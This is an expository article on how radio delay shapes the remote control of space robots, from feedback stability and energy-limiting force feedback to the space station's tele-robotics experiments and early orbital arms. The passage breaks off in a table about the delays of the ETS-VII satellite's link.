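# Communication delay in space robotics and the division of control between people and machines

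## Where the delay comes from and what it does to remote control

Space robotics is the use of machines such as jointed arms, wheeled rovers and small free-flying craft to do physical work in orbit or on other worlds. People control most of these machines from a distance, usually from Earth, and have done so since the Soviet rover Lunokhod 1 landed on the Moon in November 1970. Radio signals take time to travel, so the controllers see the robot as it was some time ago, and their commands reach it later still. Engineers deal with this delay by dividing decisions between people and software on the robot. The division differs greatly between an arm in Earth orbit and a rover on Mars, and delay is only one of the reasons.

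Suppose an arm on a satellite in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km high) is reaching for a valve when a loose flap of insulation drifts across its path. The operator sees the flap on a screen up to a few seconds late, stops the arm, and steers around it. Now suppose a rover on Mars comes upon a rock that did not show in the pictures its drivers used for planning. A picture of the rock takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth, and a command to stop takes as long again to get back. Even with Mars at its nearest, a rover moving at 4 centimetres a second would travel about 15 metres before the command arrived.

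Operators work differently depending on the delay. *Telerobotic Operations with Time Delay, Results from the ISECG GAP Assesment Team* (Wedler, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2018), written for a working group of the major space agencies, reports that operators of the International Space Station's arm send a command and wait for feedback before sending the next. Mars teams send a batch of commands that typically lasts a day. Although the arm is close enough for a person to steer, the paper adds that both kinds of robot make some urgent decisions locally, such as how hard to press on a surface or whether the ground ahead is dangerous.

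### Light time, and what comes on top

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, 299,792 km per second. The shortest possible one-way delay, called the one-way light time, is the distance divided by that speed.

| Position of the robot | Length of the signal's path | One-way light time | Round trip at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, straight overhead | 400 km | 1.3 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Low orbit, at the horizon | 2,290 km | 8 ms | 15 ms |
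| Geostationary orbit | 35,786 km | 119 ms | 239 ms |
| Low orbit, through one geostationary relay | 71,200 km or more | 0.24 s | 0.47 s |
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars at its nearest | about 55 million km | 3.1 min | 6.1 min |
| Mars at its farthest | about 401 million km | 22.3 min | 44.6 min |

The horizon figure is included because a satellite spends little time straight overhead. With the Earth's radius at 6,371 km, a satellite 400 km up comes into view at a distance of √(6,771² − 6,371²), or about 2,290 km. For Mars, popular accounts often give a rounded range of five to twenty minutes one way, which leaves out the shortest and longest delays. *Remote telepresence* (David, 2013) gives 8 to 40 minutes for the round trip, but the full range is about 6 to 45.

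An operator has to work with the round-trip delay, the time from sending a command to seeing its effect. Every computer, cable and camera on the way adds to the light time. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a paper about robots on Earth, advises engineers to measure the time between the operator's input and the actual movement, because software running time is a poor guide to it. In low orbit, the added delays far exceed the light time. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, puts the light time there at milliseconds and lists command handling, video encoding, ground routing and human authorization as further sources of delay.

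The route can matter more than any of these. Controllers commonly reach a robot in low orbit through a relay in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, where a satellite stays over one spot on Earth. The command climbs to the relay and then travels at least 35,386 km down to the robot, and the reply retraces the path. The round trip takes at least 0.47 seconds, or 0.57 seconds when the ground station and the robot are both at the edge of the relay's view. Each additional relay of this kind adds nearly half a second. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, an abstract from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, NASA's centre for robotic spacecraft), gives loop delays of half a second to two seconds, depending on the number of relays.

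Real systems have been slower than that. In *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, a survey for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, Penin and Matsumoto (2002) found typical round-trip delays of 5 to 7 seconds for robots in Earth orbit and attributed them mainly to data processing in relay stations. Light's travel time accounts for roughly a tenth of that delay. A robot arm 400 km up could therefore take longer to respond than light takes to travel to the Moon and back. But these delays reflect the ground systems of the time more than low orbit itself. In *Space Telerobotics*, Fong, Rochlis Zumbado and colleagues (2013) put the lower end for low orbit at a few hundred milliseconds.

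Lack of contact is a separate problem, though people often mistake it for delay. A contact window is a period in which a spacecraft or rover can exchange data with its controllers. A satellite at 400 km circles the Earth in about 92 minutes and stays above one ground station's horizon for at most a ninth of each orbit, or about ten minutes. Dan Lester, an astronomer at the University of Texas whom David interviewed, gives 5 to 10 minutes per antenna. He also points out that very low delay from the space station requires a direct link to the ground instead of NASA's relay satellites, and that the direct link works only during the overhead pass. After the pass, the operator must wait more than 80 minutes for the next one over the same antenna, even though the robot is only a few light-milliseconds away. That is longer than a signal ever takes to travel to Mars and back, and the wait grows if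 the Earth's rotation has carried the antenna away from the satellite's track.

### Why a late signal makes a robot overshoot

Steering is a feedback loop. The operator sees an error, say the gap between a gripper and a bolt, and moves the robot so as to shrink it. With a delay, the operator is responding to an error that has since changed. The simplest model of this is

x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

where x is the error, x′ the rate at which it changes, T the delay around the whole loop and k the strength of the correction. If k is 0.5 per second, the robot closes the gap at a speed equal to half the gap, as the operator last saw it, every second. Without delay any k works. The error shrinks smoothly, to 37% of its size in a time 1/k, and a stronger correction is simply a quicker one. With delay, a strong correction goes on pushing after the gap has closed, because the picture of the closed gap has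 not arrived yet. The robot overshoots. The operator then corrects the overshoot too late as well, and if k is large enough, each swing is wider than the one before.

At the limit of stability, between swings that die out and swings that grow, the error oscillates steadily, so we can write x = cos ωt. The left side of the equation is then −ω sin ωt and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωT). They are equal at all times if k = ω and ωT = π/2, which gives kT = π/2, or about 1.57. The loop is stable when kT is below this value, but it avoids overshoot only when kT is at most 1/e, about 0.37.

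As Penin and Matsumoto explain, a correction that arrives half a cycle late has the wrong sign, so it adds to the error it should remove and energy builds up in the system. In the model above, the delay accounts for a quarter of a cycle of this lag at the border of stability. The other quarter comes from the motion itself, because a speed takes time to add up to a change of position.

The formula turns any delay into a speed limit on correction. The table gives the shortest correction time, 1/k, for four delays.

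| Loop delay T | Typical case | Stable, but only just (0.64 T) | No overshoot (2.7 T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 s | good force feedback | 0.016 s | 0.07 s |
| 0.25 s | direct link to geostationary orbit | 0.16 s | 0.7 s |
| 2.6 s | Moon | 1.7 s | 7 s |
| 20 min | Mars, fairly near | 13 min | 54 min |

The third column gives the theoretical limit, where the wobble hardly dies away, and a careful operator would work much nearer to the fourth. Seven seconds per correction is tedious but possible for slow work on the Moon. On Mars, continuous steering at the safe setting would take most of an hour to remove the bulk of one error, and anything that moved during that time would spoil the correction.

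Human operators can anticipate and stop, which a constant k does not capture, but experiments with them still bear out the general picture. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* similarly treats delay as a limit on how fast a closed loop can respond, and supports the analysis with a tracking experiment involving a human operator. Earlier, in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) had people follow a target whose motion combined four sine waves, the fastest at 16 cycles a minute, or 3.75 seconds per cycle. A signal's round trip to the Moon takes more than two thirds of that time, so an operator who steers by the delayed picture alone will often push the wrong way.

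Delay disrupts touch sooner than sight. With force feedback, the operator feels the forces acting on the remote robot through a hand controller, and these forces change very fast when the robot touches something stiff. Fong and colleagues hold that direct control with force feedback and live high-resolution stereo video needs a delay of 0 to 25 milliseconds and a link of at least 3 megabits per second. Slower tasks tolerate more delay, and engineers can stabilise the feedback over longer delays by limiting the energy that the link feeds into the motion. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators used sight and touch to collect a sample and fit it into a slot over an artificially delayed link. They still performed well at a round-trip delay of 1 second. At 2 seconds, success in the assembly phase fell from 90% to 65%, which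 the paper attributes to contact forces arriving late during insertion.

### Move and wait

Operators can avoid the instability by making a small movement, waiting to see its result, and then making the next, instead of steering continuously. This strategy, called move-and-wait, emerged from experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with a manipulator that could slide in two directions and close its grip, under delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. People took longer as the delay grew, by an amount that the investigators could predict from performance with no delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the work to more complex tasks and found that most operators adopted move-and-wait spontaneously.

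The prediction works because each wait is equally long. Total time is roughly the time the job would take without delay, plus one delay and one human reaction time for each corrective movement. Sheridan and Ferrell set the reaction time at 0.2 seconds. With the Moon's 2.6-second delay, a job that needs 5 seconds and four corrections takes 5 + 4 × 2.8, or about 16 seconds. With a 20-minute delay, it takes an hour and twenty minutes. Move-and-wait never becomes unstable, however long the delay, but the operator must wait out the full delay to see the result of each movement.

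Ferrell's result might have depended on his manipulator being rudimentary. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that had six degrees of freedom and followed the operator's arm and hand. He produced a 3.5-second delay by running tape at 7.5 inches a second between two video recorders whose heads were 26.25 inches apart. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg, each in an easier and a harder version. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. Delay hurt most where the job needed precision, and final positioning took a larger share of the total time than it did without delay. Black had first tried longer jobs, such as joining nuts and bolts, but dropped them largely because working with the delay tired people out.

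Ferrell and his co-workers, as Penin and Matsumoto report, found that a delay of only 0.3 seconds was enough to break an operator's hand-eye coordination in continuous control. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to drive a simulated mobile robot along a set route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The drivers' brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200, which suggests that they were working harder before their driving got worse. The study also proposes 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay, because the drivers slowed no further between 400 and 500, but with only ten people, finding no difference is weak evidence for such a limit. The evidence that performance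 starts to fall between 200 and 300 milliseconds is stronger, because the drop appeared in both speed and accuracy and agrees with Ferrell's finding from sixty years earlier.

No single threshold covers all tasks, because operators can slow down to stay accurate. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes people guiding a robot arm along a path with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. When they could set their own pace, they began to move and pause, and their errors showed no clear trend as the delay grew. Once the experimenters imposed a time limit and a beat to keep up with, errors rose with the delay. Even delays far below any proposed threshold add up if a job contains enough waits. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that each extra 100 milliseconds of delay in a robot's gripper adds about 200 milliseconds to picking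 up and placing one object, because the gripper has to close once and open once, so the delay is multiplied by the number of waits, as in Ferrell's arithmetic.

### From steering to setting goals

Past a certain delay, it makes sense to stop steering and leave more of the movement to the robot. The modes of control range from direct teleoperation to onboard autonomy. In direct teleoperation, a person continuously steers the robot's movements from a distance. In shared control, the person still steers, but the robot's software corrects or limits the movement, for instance by capping contact force. In supervised autonomy (older papers call it supervisory control), a person sets a goal or task, and the robot carries it out and reports back. Fong and colleagues give the example of NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, with their daily uplink of commands and downlink of recorded data. In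 onboard autonomy, software on the robot or spacecraft makes decisions without waiting for a person. The European standard for operating spacecraft, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), defines it as the ability to manage normal or emergency operations without the ground "for a given period of time", so someone has to specify the period.

Wedler and colleagues also list scripted control, in which a person writes out the motions and forces in advance and the robot executes them. A long script can keep a robot working all day while leaving it almost nothing to decide, so hours of unattended work are weak evidence of autonomy. A robot can also switch between modes. For example, a rover might find its own way to a rock and then follow a fixed script to put a tool on it.

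Under supervised autonomy, the robot measures and corrects its own errors within milliseconds, so the long delay affects only the exchange of goals and reports. Penin and Matsumoto recommend force feedback for short delays and predictive displays (simulations that immediately show what the robot should do) for delays of several seconds. For delays of minutes, they describe supervisory control as the accepted method.

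The choice of control mode also depends on workload and repetition, which can favour autonomy even when there is no delay. Turyshev thinks direct teleoperation remains practical for difficult jobs in low orbit, as long as there is a communication link, and that delays to geostationary orbit and the Moon favour supervised autonomy with local contact detection. Yet he would also have robots in low orbit swap standard parts by themselves once people have approved the plan, because his one-megawatt data centre needs around 400 such operations a year.

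### The safe state and the decisions that cannot wait

Whether people can keep a decision for themselves depends on what happens to the robot while it waits. Let H be the time until harm arrives, D the round-trip delay, P the time people need to notice the problem, think and agree, and W the wait for the next contact window. The decision has to be local if

H < D + P + W

unless the machine can stop in a safe state, a condition in which it can wait for instructions without coming to harm.

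If the arm is 10 centimetres from the flap of insulation and moving at 2 centimetres a second, H is 5 seconds. An alert operator with a half-second loop can stop it in time, but one with a six-second loop cannot. For a rover moving at 4 centimetres a second towards a rock one metre ahead, H is 25 seconds and the loop takes at least six minutes, so the rover has to stop itself. Once it has stopped, the rock is no longer a danger, and people on Earth can choose a way around it. Delay therefore means that the machine has to make the immediate response, while people can still make the decisions that follow if some lost time is acceptable. Wedler and colleagues recommend stopping to wait for a person whenever the onboard software cannot find a solution within its tested limits.

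For stopping to work, the robot must first recognise that something is wrong, and its surroundings must stay still. If they change, people will be making decisions from an outdated picture, which the same paper lists among the hazards of delay.

JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), which describes the laboratory's practice on missions such as Voyager and Galileo, calls for an onboard response to a fault only if the ground cannot practically respond or if the fault needs action within two weeks. Controllers on the ground handle all other faults. The usual onboard response, called "safing", stops the running command sequence, switches off nonessential equipment and turns the spacecraft so that it can receive signals from Earth and, in most cases, transmit back. The spacecraft must be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks, and its fault protection does not restart the interrupted sequence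 on its own.

Two weeks is about 450 times the longest round-trip light time to Mars, so light time cannot determine the allowance. Nearly all of it is for P and W, which cover finding out what broke, agreeing on a repair and getting a turn on the antennas, plus a margin. ECSS similarly requires a safe mode that lasts significantly longer than the ground's reaction time.

The arrangement fails when stopping does the harm. If a spacecraft shuts down its engine halfway through braking into orbit around a planet, it will fly past, and any new command will arrive too late to prevent this. During such critical events, JPL reverses its usual priorities, and the onboard software must put finishing the manoeuvre on time ahead of the spacecraft's safety.

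## Astronauts on the space station controlling robots on the ground

Astronauts on the International Space Station have operated robots on Earth to rehearse a future mission in which a crew orbiting Mars or the Moon controls robots on the surface. Davis (2015), in *Telerobotics*, traces the European experiments to 2012, when Sunita Williams controlled a Lego robot from orbit. The experiments are useful for studying delay because the round-trip delay ranged from 20 milliseconds to almost a second, even though the station always flies at about the same height. Most of the difference came from the route the signals took.

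### Kontur-2: a direct link for a few minutes

Kontur-2, a project of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Russian partners, had the shortest delay. Its two-axis joystick, installed in the station's Russian segment in August 2015, had motors that could push back against the hand with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag. Artigas, Riecke and colleagues report in *Force-Feedback Teleoperation of On-Ground Robots from the International Space Station* that the round-trip delay over a direct radio link to Germany was 20 to 30 milliseconds, rising as the station moved from overhead towards the horizon. The radio signal's travel time accounts for about 3 milliseconds of this when the station is overhead and 15 at the horizon, so the equipment must have added roughly another 15.

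Two cosmonauts, Oleg Kononenko and Sergey Volkov, took part in 23 sessions between August and December 2015. In nine of them, they controlled a small arm in DLR's laboratory near Munich, using it to follow paths, fit a peg into a slot and press on hard surfaces. Both managed the tasks and called them easy. But Riecke, Artigas and colleagues found in *KONTUR-2 Mission* that people positioned the arm less accurately in weightlessness than on the ground, so delay did not cause all of the error. Extra damping in the joystick recovered part of the lost accuracy.

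Other sessions ran partly over the internet to a robotics institute in St Petersburg, with a round-trip delay of about 85 milliseconds. The cosmonauts touched lit targets with one robot arm and drove a small vehicle through a labyrinth. The vehicle had no sensors to detect obstacles, so software calculated its distance from them on a map and made the joystick push back as the vehicle came close. In five more sessions, a cosmonaut moved one arm of DLR's humanoid robot Justin while an operator in St Petersburg moved the other, and together they picked up a ball.

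These delays apply to commands and forces. Video took noticeably longer because the link up to the station carried only 256 kilobits a second and the pictures needed compressing. The Russian team therefore also showed the cosmonauts a 3D model of the robot that was drawn from its position data and updated faster than the video.

The direct link's contact windows were short. DLR (2015) reports that in the first test, the link took almost five minutes to come up, possibly because part of the station blocked the antenna. That left four minutes for the experiment.

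### Interact: more time, more delay

ESA's Interact experiment was too long to fit into one pass of the space station. On 7 September 2015, the Danish astronaut Andreas Mogensen drove a rover across a room in the Netherlands and used its arm to put a metal peg into a hole. The hole left less than a sixth of a millimetre of clearance, according to ESA's *Slam dunk for Andreas in space controlling rover on ground* (2015), and the peg had to go in 4 cm to close an electrical contact. Davis reports that Mogensen needed 45 minutes to get used to the controls and finish the job, and under 10 minutes for a second attempt. The link was the same both times, so he probably spent much of the first 45 minutes learning.

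The experiment's signals were delayed because they went through NASA's relay satellites, then by way of New Mexico and Houston to a transatlantic cable. Sources disagree about the length of the delay. ESA's *Communication setup for Interact Centaur experiment* (2015) gives a figure approaching one second, the Danish Aerospace Company gives up to 0.8 seconds, and Davis gives half a second. Half a second is too short because the relay alone takes at least 0.47 seconds, and the cable and computers add more. *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* gives about 820 milliseconds for ESA's earlier force-feedback tests from the station and reports that Interact used the same setup. About 0.8 seconds is therefore the best estimate.

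To help Mogensen deal with the delay, his screen showed markers and a predictive display of his pending commands. Eureka Magazine's *Astronaut in space uses force-feedback to control rover on Earth* calls the force-feedback method model-mediated control. The hand controller produces forces from a local model of the remote surface instead of waiting for every measurement to arrive.

Force feedback matters a great deal for this kind of work. In the assembly trials in *Human-Robot Interface*, the success rate fell from 90% to 40% when the operator had no force feedback, even without added delay. The slot in those trials had a tolerance of 2 millimetres, about twelve times that of Mogensen's slot.

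Data volume can cause far longer delays than the signal's route. For another of Mogensen's experiments, ESA had to send five video streams to the station over a link of about one megabit a second. In early tests, the video arrived up to a minute late and out of sync, and engineers had to fix this before he used the system from orbit.

### How delay adds energy to the feedback

Even if every part of it works perfectly, a delayed force-feedback link can give back more energy than a person puts into it, unlike a spring, which gives back at most the energy used to press it.

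Suppose a robot presses on a surface that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre. The operator pushes the handle forward 2 cm in one second and pulls it back over the next second. Without delay, the force rises steadily to 10 newtons and then falls again. The operator puts 0.1 joules into the spring on the way in and gets all of it back on the way out.

If the force reaches the hand half a second late, the operator feels nothing for the first half-second, and the force has risen to only 5 newtons when the handle has gone the full 2 cm. By then the operator has done 0.025 joules of work. On the way back, the force rises to 10 newtons and then falls to 5, pushing the handle in the direction it is already moving. It averages 7.5 newtons over 2 cm, so the operator receives 0.15 joules. This is 0.125 joules more than the operator put in, although the spring has returned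 only the energy it absorbed.

If the operator's grip is loose, the extra energy throws the handle back too far, and the robot follows. When the operator pushes forward again to correct this, the next contact adds more energy, and the handle and robot begin to oscillate. In ESA's *Ground-based rover’s touch shared with astronaut in space*, the DLR researcher Aaron Pereira describes a robot that gets out of step with its controller and may end up "vibrating like crazy".

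### The time-domain passivity approach

Engineers could prevent this with constant damping, which makes the handle feel as if it moved through oil. But the damping has to be strong enough for the worst case, so the operator pays for it all the time. The time-domain passivity approach, which Kontur-2 used, adds damping only when the link is about to give out too much energy. (A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received.)

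Software at each end of the link repeats the same steps, typically a thousand times a second:

1. It multiplies force by velocity and by the length of the time step, which gives the energy that has just passed through that end.
2. It adds this energy to one of two running totals, one for energy going into the link and one for energy coming out.
3. It sends the "in" total to the other end, along with the usual commands or forces.
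4. It compares its own "out" total with the latest "in" total from the other end. If "out" is about to exceed "in", it removes the difference.

The totals arrive late, but this is safe because they can only grow, so an old total may understate the energy available but never overstate it. The method therefore also works despite lost data and a changing delay. Kontur-2 used the same controller settings in orbit and for training over the internet, where the delay averaged 65 milliseconds and 5 to 15% of packets were lost.

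At the operator's end, the software removes surplus energy by weakening the force in the handle. In the example below, the handle moves back at 0.1 metres a second and the incoming force is 10 newtons. With time steps of 10 milliseconds, the full force would give the operator 10 millijoules per step.

| Step | "In" total last received from the robot | "Out" total so far | "Out" total at full force | Force the operator feels |
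|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 mJ | 0 mJ | 10 mJ | 10 N |
| 2 | 25 mJ | 10 mJ | 20 mJ | 10 N |
| 3 | 25 mJ | 20 mJ | 30 mJ | 5 N |
| 4 | 25 mJ | 25 mJ | 35 mJ | 0 N |
| 5 | 33 mJ | 25 mJ | 35 mJ | 8 N |

In step 3, applying the full force would use 5 millijoules more than the total, so the software adds damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre, which reduces the force by 5 newtons at this speed. In step 4 no energy is left, so the handle goes slack until a new total arrives in step 5.

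At the robot's end, the software slows the commanded movement instead. If the robot is pushing with 10 newtons and has 4 millijoules left, it can advance only 0.4 millimetres, even if the command was for 1 millimetre. The other 0.6 millimetres are lost, so the robot's position no longer matches that of the astronaut's hand.

These two corrections also distort the force the operator feels. Panzirsch, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Force Transparency of Time Domain Passivity Approach*, measured this effect on a pair of one-axis devices. With a round-trip delay of 150 milliseconds, a wall felt only 32% as stiff as the controller's setting, and at 400 milliseconds, 27%. The force also flickered. The problem was worst when the operator began to let go of the wall, because information about the returning energy took a full round trip to arrive. The handle went slack during that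 time, and a hand still leaning on it could fall back into the wall.

Their remedy gives the operator's end, in advance, some of the energy that the wall will probably return, and softens the robot's coupling so that the same energy cannot be released twice. This removed the slack moments at delays up to 800 milliseconds, as long as the operator moved slowly. At a delay of 400 milliseconds, 58% of the force still disappeared when contact lasted less than the signal's round trip.

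Coelho, Singh and colleagues (2020) note in *Smoother Position-Drift Compensation for Time Domain Passivity Approach based Teleoperation* that earlier methods of correcting lost position either limited the force feedback too much or added jolts that could harm the equipment and the operator. Their gentler method kept the positions of the operator's device and the robot matched at round-trip delays of up to 500 milliseconds.

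### Analog-1: collecting rocks by touch

In the Analog-1 experiment in late 2019, the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano controlled ESA's Interact rover, in a hangar in the Netherlands, from the space station through relay satellites. Panzirsch, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring planet geology through force-feedback telemanipulation from orbit*, report a round-trip delay of 770 to 850 milliseconds, with 1.27% of the data packets lost. Parmitano's hand controller could move and turn in every direction and returned forces in all six axes, so he could feel the weight of a rock as well as the ground.

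With so much delay, the ordinary passivity method makes the robot drift badly even when it touches nothing. The software includes the forces that move the arm in its energy calculation, so it calculates a surplus even in free space and slows the arm down. DLR developed a variant for high delays that uses only the contact force measured at the robot's hand. As Panzirsch, Bechtel and Hulin (2024) explain in *Model-Augmented Energy-Flow Reference for High-Delay Telemanipulation*, the arm then follows the operator exactly in free space and stops when it hits something. It presses only after the contact signal has reached the operator, the operator has decided to push, and the energy of that push has reached the robot. Every deliberate push therefore starts at least one round trip late, as if the software enforced a move-and-wait strategy, but the robot cannot hit anything with much force while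 the operator is still unaware of the contact.

The same paper proposes a way to shorten the wait. The operator presses on a simulated copy of the surface, and the energy spent there is sent to the robot with the command. The robot can then press immediately wherever the copy shows a surface, but it still holds back when it touches anything unexpected. The method worked in laboratory tests with a delay of 1.6 seconds.

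Parmitano drove the robot to three sites, discussed the rocks by voice with geologists in Germany, and picked up the samples. ESA's *Astronaut Luca feeling the force, to advance rover control* reports that he finished on schedule. According to eoPortal, he had needed less than half of the allotted hour in an earlier trial run. People made nearly all the decisions, but the robot limited its own contact forces and, because the container was always in the same place, could put each rock away automatically.

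A test with one astronaut in a level hangar can show that such work is possible, but not how much the delay slowed it. Other difficulties were clearer. Krueger, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Designing and Testing a Robotic Avatar for Space-to-Ground Teleoperation*, found that Parmitano lost a lot of time switching between the joystick, the hand controller and the mouse. He also forgot that he could turn the rover's head camera, so he looked around with the camera on its gripper instead. He had trained months earlier, and the only people on the line to help were the geologists, who did not know the controls well.

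### Choosing how much to delegate

Astronauts had already tried letting robots make more of the decisions. Beginning in June 2013, three astronauts on the space station took turns using preprogrammed commands to have NASA's K10 rover in California unroll strips of film for a mock radio telescope. Terry Fong of NASA told Davis that signals took only a second to make the round trip, so the astronaut could watch the robot work and take over as soon as it had a problem.

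DLR went further with SUPVIS Justin, which ran three sessions in 2017 and 2018. Astronauts commanded Justin from a tablet on the station, and Leidner (2015), in *Paper at 2015 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction*, describes the commands as whole tasks. The delay on the station's link did not require such supervised autonomy. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* (2022), which some of the engineers wrote, reports that the astronauts sometimes found the tablet limiting and wanted to be more immersed in the robot's surroundings. After Analog-1, by contrast, Parmitano asked whether the robot could do more by itself. The delays of the two experiments cannot explain these wishes, because the astronauts in each wanted the kind of control that their experiment had left out.

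The engineers responded by letting the operator choose how much to automate, an approach they call scalable autonomy. They first tried it on Mount Etna in the summer of 2022, when the former astronaut Thomas Reiter controlled the rover from a nearby town. He often let the software find and pick up rocks. He made less use of automatic driving, which required him to place markers on a map, and the engineers took this as a sign that it was more effort than using the joystick. They concluded that more automation does not always mean less work for the astronaut, contrary to what they had assumed.

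### Surface Avatar: one astronaut and four robots

Surface Avatar, a DLR and ESA campaign that also began in 2022, applied the idea to a team of robots near Munich. Lii, Krueger and colleagues (2024) describe its first full session, in July 2023, in which an astronaut directed Justin, a rover and a robotic lander. The robots worked one after another to return a simulated sample tube and set up a seismometer. In January 2024, robots handled a component together for the first time, and a small four-legged robot called Bert joined them to explore tight spaces. The astronaut could choose between direct teleoperation, shared control and supervised autonomy.

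DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) describes the last session, on 24 July 2025, in which the American astronaut Jonny Kim worked with four robots. Kim told Spot, a larger four-legged robot with a gripper, to find sample containers and bring them to a transfer station, and told Justin to carry them from there to the lander. Both worked autonomously while he did other tasks. He steered the Interact rover by hand to pick up another container. The rover also carried Bert to a cave and used its arm to lift Bert down.

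Then Bert could not walk, because the team on the ground had deliberately jammed one of its legs. Bert's software uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and keeps those that score well. Kim had the robot try one gait after another and scored each, until it found a way to walk on three legs. The robot handled the detailed leg movements while Kim judged what counted as good enough. He then steered Bert through the cave with a joystick, using the view from its cameras.

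DLR had also trained a chatbot, Neal AI, on the experiment. It used a language model from the French company Mistral AI and, during Kim's preparation, answered his questions about what the robots could do and how the controls worked. It did not command the robots. DLR suggests that such an assistant could help crews near Mars, who may wait 40 minutes for an answer from Earth. One could also have helped Parmitano with his forgotten camera. His delay from Earth was less than a second, but nobody on his voice line knew the controls well enough.

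Kim completed every task, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours. The site was prepared and the account is DLR's own, so this is modest evidence of how the robots would manage on unfamiliar ground. Panzirsch, Bechtel and Hulin put the round trip over a geostationary link to the station at about 800 milliseconds, and Parmitano had steered an arm by touch at that delay. Kim could therefore have steered any one of his robots himself, but he delegated because he could not steer all four at once.

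### Should crews control Mars robots from orbit?

At Mars, the same arrangement would save far more time. In 2012 a group that included Harley Thronson of NASA and the astronomer Dan Lester made the case for it. In *Low-Latency Telerobotics from Mars Orbit*, Valinia, Garvin and colleagues (2012) argue that people in orbit could examine and choose samples through a robot almost as if they were on the surface, without the cost and danger of landing. Riecke and colleagues point out that landing people also means landing a rocket to bring them back.

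A signal from Phobos, the nearer of Mars's two moons, would take 40 to 58 milliseconds to reach a robot at the Martian equator and return, compared with 6 to 45 minutes from Earth. Even with some equipment delay added, that is close to the 85 milliseconds at which the cosmonauts drove their vehicle through the labyrinth. Phobos also stays above such a robot's horizon for about four hours at a time, much longer than the station's passes over Germany. The round trip from Deimos, the farther moon, would take about 150 milliseconds. Gernhardt, Crues and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation Based Studies of Low Latency Teleoperations for NASA Exploration Missions*, describe tests of a simulated arm and rover at five delays, representing control from positions that range from the Martian surface to Phobos, Deimos and a high orbit.

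The obvious objection to having a crew control robots from Mars orbit is cost. Orbiting is cheaper than landing, but a crewed flight is still enormously more expensive than sending rovers, which already work on Mars without a crew nearby. Staying in orbit would spare the crew the landing and the launch from the surface, but they would still face radiation and weightlessness on the long journey. Weightlessness made people less accurate in the Kontur-2 experiment.

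The steering delay is also only part of the reason work on Mars takes so long. Davis notes that precision tasks with NASA's Curiosity rover can take days, partly because of signal travel time. Whole teams also check decisions that an astronaut in orbit would make in a moment. A crew would save most of those days only if mission managers let it act without the checks. Scientific advice would still arrive from Earth after the full delay. Parmitano could talk to his geologists as he worked, but a crew at Mars would have to choose the rocks alone or wait for an answer. Krueger and colleagues expect text messages to work better than voice there. Fong, who was among those making the case in 2012, told Davis it was "a little misleading" to think that a short delay solves everything. In his view, people nearby add options that controllers on Earth do not have.

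Better software further weakens the case for having astronauts control robots from orbit. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues considered full automation impractical for grasping unknown rocks on rough ground, but two years later Reiter let software do it on Etna. Controllers on Earth could give a robot the same order that Kim gave Spot, and the delay would add minutes to the whole job instead of to every movement. An orbiting crew would help most with work that software cannot finish and that needs many small corrections, such as freeing a stuck mechanism by feel.

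Even an unforeseen fault does not always require someone nearby. Bert could stand safely at the mouth of the cave for as long as needed, so people on Earth could have rated its gaits too. With a 20-minute round-trip signal delay, ten attempts would have taken three hours and twenty minutes. That is longer than Kim's entire session, but short compared with a Mars rover mission, which can last for years.

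## Controlling robot arms in low orbit from the ground

The astronauts who steered robots on Earth had a delay of less than a second. Ground controllers operating an arm in orbit have usually waited several times longer. Two early systems, Germany's ROTEX in 1993 and Japan's ETS-VII satellite from 1997, had round-trip delays of about 5 to 7 seconds, longer than the 2.6 seconds a radio signal needs to reach the Moon and come back.

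### Where the seconds went

The ROTEX arm flew inside the Space Shuttle Columbia. DLR's *ROTEX (1988–1993)* gives the delay as 5 to 7 seconds. Dyna-Vision's *Vision-guided grasping in Space* explains that the delay varied because the signals passed through several satellites in turn, and through computer centres and cables on the ground.

Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues (2004), in *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling*, report a measured delay of 6 to 7 seconds with the satellite 550 km up. The delay differed between sessions but hardly changed within a session. According to Oda (2001), in *ETS-VII*, commands went from Tsukuba, near Tokyo, to a NASA centre in Maryland, on to New Mexico, up to a NASA relay satellite and down to ETS-VII. Japan's space agency had planned to use its own relay satellite, but the launch was delayed, so the agency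 borrowed one of NASA's. A rocket failure then left the Japanese relay in the wrong orbit, and the agency had to rely on NASA's for the whole mission.

The table divides the round trip into parts. The first two figures follow from the distances, assuming that cables carried the signals across the Pacific, and the fourth is the remainder.

| Part of the round trip | Time |
|---|---|
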